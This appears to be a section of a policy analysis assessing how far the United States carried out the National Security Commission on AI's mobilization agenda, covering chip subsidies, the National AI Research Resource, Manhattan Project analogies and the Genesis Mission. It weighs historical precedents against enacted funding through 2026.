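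The commission tried to cover both possibilities, but most of its budget went to research and chips. Its proposals for adoption, such as the digital corps and faster purchasing, were cheaper and drew less on famous precedents. Later writers have favored a broader approach. In *Tech Edge*, Girishankar (2026) argued that winning the technology race does not depend on any single breakthrough, and that the United States must compete across many technologies and learn to build quickly and at scale.

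This weakens the appeal to the Manhattan Project more than the appeal to wartime industry, which succeeded largely by producing known designs in enormous numbers. The agricultural extension service may be a still closer precedent. Congress set it up in 1914 to teach farmers methods that colleges and research stations had already worked out.

### Who bears the costs, and who gains

Critics also objected to making the comparison at all, whether or not it was accurate. The Nation accused the commission of reviving the Cold War habit of announcing a weapons "gap," with China in place of the Soviet Union and AI in place of bombers and missiles. It predicted that leading universities would become outposts of the Pentagon and that scholars with the slightest connection to China would lose their jobs. It also predicted that medical research and climate policy would lack resources while the country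 entered an open-ended arms race.

The charge about the gap has a precedent in the "missile gap" of around 1960, when American politicians warned that Moscow was ahead and satellite photographs then showed that the United States was. The commission was more careful, conceding that most indexes still put America in front. But it cited Cold War examples of what alarm can achieve and said much less about false alarms. A forecast that China might take the lead within a decade is also hard to disprove before the money is spent.

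The criticism goes too far on universities. The commission wanted four times as much funding for civilian AI research as for defense AI research, and much of it would have gone through civilian agencies. The prediction about Chinese scholars is also hard to reconcile with the commission's plan to offer green cards, subject to security vetting, to foreigners who earn doctorates in science and engineering at American universities. But the commission also wanted stricter visa checks to prevent "problematic research collaborations," and CNAS praised the Trump administration for refusing visas to Chinese nationals with direct ties to universities affiliated with the Chinese army. Under such rules, officials judge people by where they studied or worked. Officials could apply the rules narrowly, but The Nation had good reason to fear that they would not.

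An arms race is the most serious of these dangers. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because it did not expect China or Russia to comply. Chinese officials can have the same doubt about the United States, which gives each government a reason to go faster. The proposed talks on crisis stability might slow this down, but they depend on cooperation from the country that the rest of the plan is designed to beat. In the United States, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the commission should have insisted on civil rights protections before the military and intelligence agencies deployed AI systems widely.

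The commission's membership made its warnings easier to doubt. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all sold computing, helped write a plan for the government to buy much more of it. Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained only on the chapters on the foundations of military AI and on research funding. VentureBeat named no one else as abstaining, although Jassy was then running Amazon's cloud business and Catz was running Oracle. An abstention also covers only the vote, which came after the commissioners had worked on the report for two years.

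In its defense, NSCAI cited its openness and bipartisan agreement. It had held about 15 hours of public sessions, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment and released over 2,500 pages in response to records requests. Some of that openness came under legal pressure, because a federal judge ruled in a suit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that open-records and open-meetings laws applied to the commission. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats does little to rule out the influence of commercial interests that both share.

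In this respect the AI competition is much like the Second World War, when executives known as dollar-a-year men ran parts of the war economy while their companies went on paying them. The government needed their knowledge, just as the commission needed executives' knowledge in 2021. But Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated war contracts and attacked the practice. The case for mobilizing would be easier to trust if its supporters also called for that kind of oversight.

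### What supporters take from the history

CNAS, one of the commission's allies, gave a better answer to these differences than denying them when it argued that the government should return to the successful technology policies of the Second World War and the Cold War without "heavy-handed interventions" such as picking winners and losers. That condition excludes much of the Second World War mobilization, in which officials routinely picked winners and the government owned many of the factories. It leaves mostly the Cold War's generous support for research and education.

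CNAS asked Congress to raise federal research funding to at least 2% of GDP by 2030, twice the minimum the commission proposed and more than the peak reached in 1964. Even that increase would not restore the country's former share of the world's research spending, which by CNAS's figures fell from nearly 70% in 1960 to 28% in 2018. In *Linking National Security and Innovation*, CSIS also judged spending on national security research too low compared with earlier contests. It counted the present contest as the fourth in which the United States has sought technological leadership to meet a strategic challenge.

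Atkinson used the past most carefully. He wrote that the system of laboratories, agencies and defense contracts that Washington built between the 1940s and the 1960s helped produce jet aircraft, the internet and GPS. He said this system depended on conditions that no longer exist, when government had a larger role in innovation than business did, few American companies produced much abroad, and allies had limited abilities of their own. He therefore wanted an equally ambitious new system, designed around commercial technology and competition from China.

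Most of the objections don't defeat this version of the appeal, because it uses the differences to guide the design of a new system. It is weakest in its evidence that the old system won the Cold War. Atkinson himself described the Soviet economy as structurally incapable of flourishing. The United States might have beaten such an opponent with a worse system, so its victory cannot show how much a better one would achieve against China.

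## Did the United States mobilize as the commission asked?

The United States mobilized as the commission asked in chip manufacturing, but in little else. Congress gave chip manufacturers more than the commission had requested. It adopted smaller versions of several other proposals and did not adopt the rest. Federal spending on civilian AI research stayed at about a tenth of the level the commission had proposed for fiscal 2026.

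| Recommendation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grants for chip plants ($15 billion) | Enacted, at $39 billion |
| Chip research and packaging ($19 billion) | Enacted in weaker form, at $11 billion |
| National Technology Foundation | Enacted in weaker form, as a directorate of the NSF |
| National AI Research Resource | Enacted in weaker form, as a pilot without a permanent law |
| US Digital Service Academy | Enacted in weaker form, as Pentagon scholarships |
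| Armed forces ready for AI by 2025 | Partly met, with no agreed test |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Not enacted |
| NDEA II | Not enacted |
| Non-defense AI R&D of $32 billion a year | Not enacted; spending is about $3.3 billion |

### What Congress passed

The commission's clearest successes came before it finished its work. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021) that lawmakers put 19 of its recommendations into the defense act for fiscal 2021, which became law two months before the final report. Many were modest, such as testing recruits' computational thinking and training human resources staff to recruit AI specialists. The article also credits the commission with shaping more than 190 laws in 2021, which cannot be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 that year. After the final report, the commission's executive director,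 Ylli Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that it had about six months to promote the "low-hanging fruit." He hoped the White House and Congress would take up the "big moves."

The largest U.S. step was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants and a 25% tax credit for chip plants. The program cannot have originated in the commission's final report, because the authority for the incentives came earlier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces it to the defense act for fiscal 2021. Congress funded the incentives after a global chip shortage had halted car factories. No comparable shock prompted action on the rest of the commission's program.

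Chip research fared worse than chip factories. The Commerce Department canceled the award for a national research center in 2025, and canceled or paused awards for packaging. In August 2026, GAO found that the department's plan for re-establishing the center lacked detail. Manufacturing Dive reported that the activities involved accounted for $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had appropriated.

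The 2022 act also gave a legal basis to the NSF's new Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which does some of what the commission wanted from a National Technology Foundation. The act authorized $20 billion for the directorate over five years, while the commission wanted its foundation to spend that much in its fifth year alone. The idea of a technology directorate came from the Endless Frontier Act, a Senate bill of May 2020, so it did not originate with the commission either. An authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress has since given the NSF and other science agencies far less than the act allowed (deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, *AI innovation*, Atlantic Council, 2026).

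The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers outside the big companies access to computing power, data and software. The commission supported it, but so did academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li had campaigned for a national research cloud for more than five years, according to Tech Brew (2025). A task force set up by Congress recommended $2.6 billion over six years. The resource has received about $30 million a year, or 7% of the yearly average the task force recommended.

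The NSF started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The pilot was due to expire after two years, but the NSF is turning it into a permanent program (GovExec, 2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators, and that the NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it. The CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law, has support from both parties, but the House Science Committee (2026) was still working on amendments in June.

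Congress did not create the Technology Competitiveness Council, and in 2024 Schmidt's later organization, SCSP, was still asking for one. In November 2025, Donald Trump chose his science adviser and the existing National Science and Technology Council to coordinate AI research across the government. The commission had expected the existing councils to be too narrow for this job.

NDEA II never became law. The Pentagon's Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which Congress authorized in the defense act for fiscal 2023, loosely resembles the proposed Digital Service Academy. The Pentagon's program has no campus and pays for students to attend existing universities. In return, they must work for the Pentagon for a period, rather than anywhere in the government.

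The 2025 deadline for military readiness is harder to judge, because the commission left the Pentagon to define success. The defense act for fiscal 2026 became law just as the deadline ran out. It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, while others require it to write standards for using AI and to set up a steering committee of senior officials. The armed forces were already using Claude by then, as the dispute with Anthropic revealed, so they had acquired advanced AI before settling how to govern it.

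### Public and private money

The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defense AI R&D in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, against the commission's target of $16 billion. DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan found that spending has been at about that level for four years, but they still consider $32 billion a year "a worthy goal." CSIS doubts that even the original path is feasible while federal research budgets are shrinking.

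Private AI investment, by contrast, was $109 billion in 2024, more than the commission's whole five-year program of civilian AI research would have cost. *Science*, the White House's July report on research (Kratsios, 2026), put R&D spending across all fields at about $700 billion a year for companies and about $200 billion for the federal government.

These figures undermine the commission's broader claim that even large technology companies could not be expected to match China's resources. According to deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, American companies still release the most capable models, although the gap is narrowing. The United States has so far kept its lead without the research program that the commission thought necessary.

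That is weaker evidence against public funding than it looks, because the commission's warning about China covered a decade, and half of that decade remains. Companies also built on decades of federally funded research, so a shortfall in federal funding today might not show in products for many years. CSIS argues that public and private R&D are complements, because public money tends to produce early knowledge that private money then turns into products. On this view, companies underinvest in early research because much of the benefit goes to others. The reasoning is standard economics and probably sound, but it doesn't establish how much Congress should spend.

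The commission's narrower claim, that some necessary work would attract too little private money, has proved more accurate. A university researcher with any access to AI chips typically has one to eight, according to a Stanford report that deBlanc-Knowles and Pan cite, while an industry researcher may have thousands. This limits what academics can discover and how well they can check what companies report about their own models.

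According to CSIS, companies have too little reason to fund research on subjects such as interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers), cybersecurity and privacy. AI companies do pay for research on all three, since an unreliable product loses customers, but they choose which questions to study and how much to publish. The government has some capacity of its own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations of advanced models.

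Closing these gaps would cost much less than the commission's full program. The task force's budget for NAIRR averages about $430 million a year, and Congress could fund both NAIRR and a large increase in safety research with a small fraction of $32 billion. Private investment has left much less reason to double federal AI research every year, but the government still has reason to fund research that others can inspect and computing that others can use.

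### From NSC-68 to a Manhattan Project for AI

As the commission's program stalled, appeals to history became bolder. SCSP took its name from the Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger led in the 1950s. It modeled its 2024 strategy on NSC-68, the secret April 1950 paper that set out the American policy of containing the Soviet Union through a military buildup. SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) credits NSC-68 with "purpose, clarity, and structure," and quotes Dean Acheson, secretary of state in 1950, who said its aim was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top government.

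SCSP took from this precedent both its urgency and its picture of a world divided in two. It described China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors" and the competition with them as existential. But in *Reimagine the Endless Frontier*, the chapter on innovation, SCSP asked for federal R&D to reach 1% of GDP by 2030, the same floor the commission had wanted. It also proposed national programs, each under a manager accountable for the result. For artificial general intelligence, it asked only for a task force to write a strategy.

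NSC-68 is a discouraging model for anyone who hopes a well-argued paper will move a government. Truman held off on the buildup it recommended until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in November 2024, when it made a Manhattan Project-like program for AI the leading recommendation of its annual report. The commission offered no specific investment strategies, according to *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024), but it did suggest some tools. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI companies, along with commensurate funding, and the Pentagon would assign the effort a "DX rating" (Rinko, 2024, *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*).

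A DX rating is the highest priority the government can put on a defense order, and suppliers must fill such orders before all others. It descends from the priority ratings of the Second World War, and it would have added some of the compulsion that Schmidt's commission had left out. The proposal did not call for wartime secrecy or government-run laboratories. Kuiken, one of the US-China commissioners, told Axios that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry." Industry did do much of the work, but the Army commanded the bomb project.

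Critics objected that the US-China commission gave no evidence of a comparable Chinese program. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," but the commission's annual report of nearly 800 pages mentioned artificial general intelligence only in connection with the recommendation itself. China's published 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its targets were for industrial growth and did not describe a crash program to match human intelligence. Critics also objected that the recommendations ignored AI safety, although the same recommendations asked Congress to look into safety certificates for imported consumer products.

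Kuiken replied that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025 gave this some support. But a good model from a private company is not evidence of a state program, and an argument that does not depend on evidence could justify almost any expense. Chinese officials could also cite the American recommendation to support a program of their own.

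On the danger of losing control of such a system, Kuiken accepted that there were risks to confront "along the way" and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency. Neither answered the objection, because it matters much less which government owns the system if its developers cannot control it.

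### The Genesis Mission

Congress did not create the program, but a year later Trump made the same comparison. His order of November 24, 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." Its purpose differs from that of the 2024 proposal. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in a single research platform, with the aim of doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

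The Manhattan Project is a natural reference for the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of it. The order has the project's urgency, at least on paper. It gave the secretary of energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them. It also has a little of the project's secrecy, with vetting for users and rules on classified and export-controlled material, though it invites universities, companies and even foreign partners to take part. Central control is weaker than in the Manhattan Project, because the department runs the platform but other agencies keep their own missions and budgets.

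The order provides no money. In seven places it makes parts of the work depend on available appropriations, a limit that the bomb project hardly had. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission would last only if Congress wrote it into law and spent more on research.

Officials nevertheless compared Genesis in scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). The announced funding does not support that comparison. The department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), and later opened a $293 million competition for research teams. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing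 initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department added $159 million for a second phase and $96 million for early-career researchers in October 2026. Even if none of these amounts overlap, they total less than $0.9 billion, about 3% of the atomic bomb's cost in 2020 dollars.

Companies have promised more than that. Eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from AMD, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The pledges are mostly of the companies' own products, so they probably cost the companies less than $2.4 billion, and they may also win future customers. Argonne National Laboratory is planning a center with 100,000 AI chips, which would be financed largely by private investors, according to Smith (2026) in *Argonne Seeks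 Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. That would reverse the wartime pattern, in which companies ran factories that the government had paid for.

Genesis has so little money of its own that some fear it will draw funds from other research. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Joe Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should not replace research at other agencies. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

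The White House science report of July 2026 also looks back to World War II, but to the planning for peacetime science that began during it. Trump commissioned the report with a letter modeled on Franklin Roosevelt's request to Vannevar Bush for such a plan. The letter also mentions the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Trump wanted to "recapture the urgency" of the last century. Kratsios, his science adviser, answered that the government should set clear scientific goals and "mobilize the full force of our enterprise" around them.

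Kratsios mainly wants agencies to spend their existing research money differently, with faster grants, more support for individual scientists and less reliance on what he calls "legacy institutions." These remedies differ from Bush's and have little to do with wartime command. In August the NSF presented a $100 million program of regional AI computing hubs as a response to his report. That amount is more than three times what NAIRR receives in a year.
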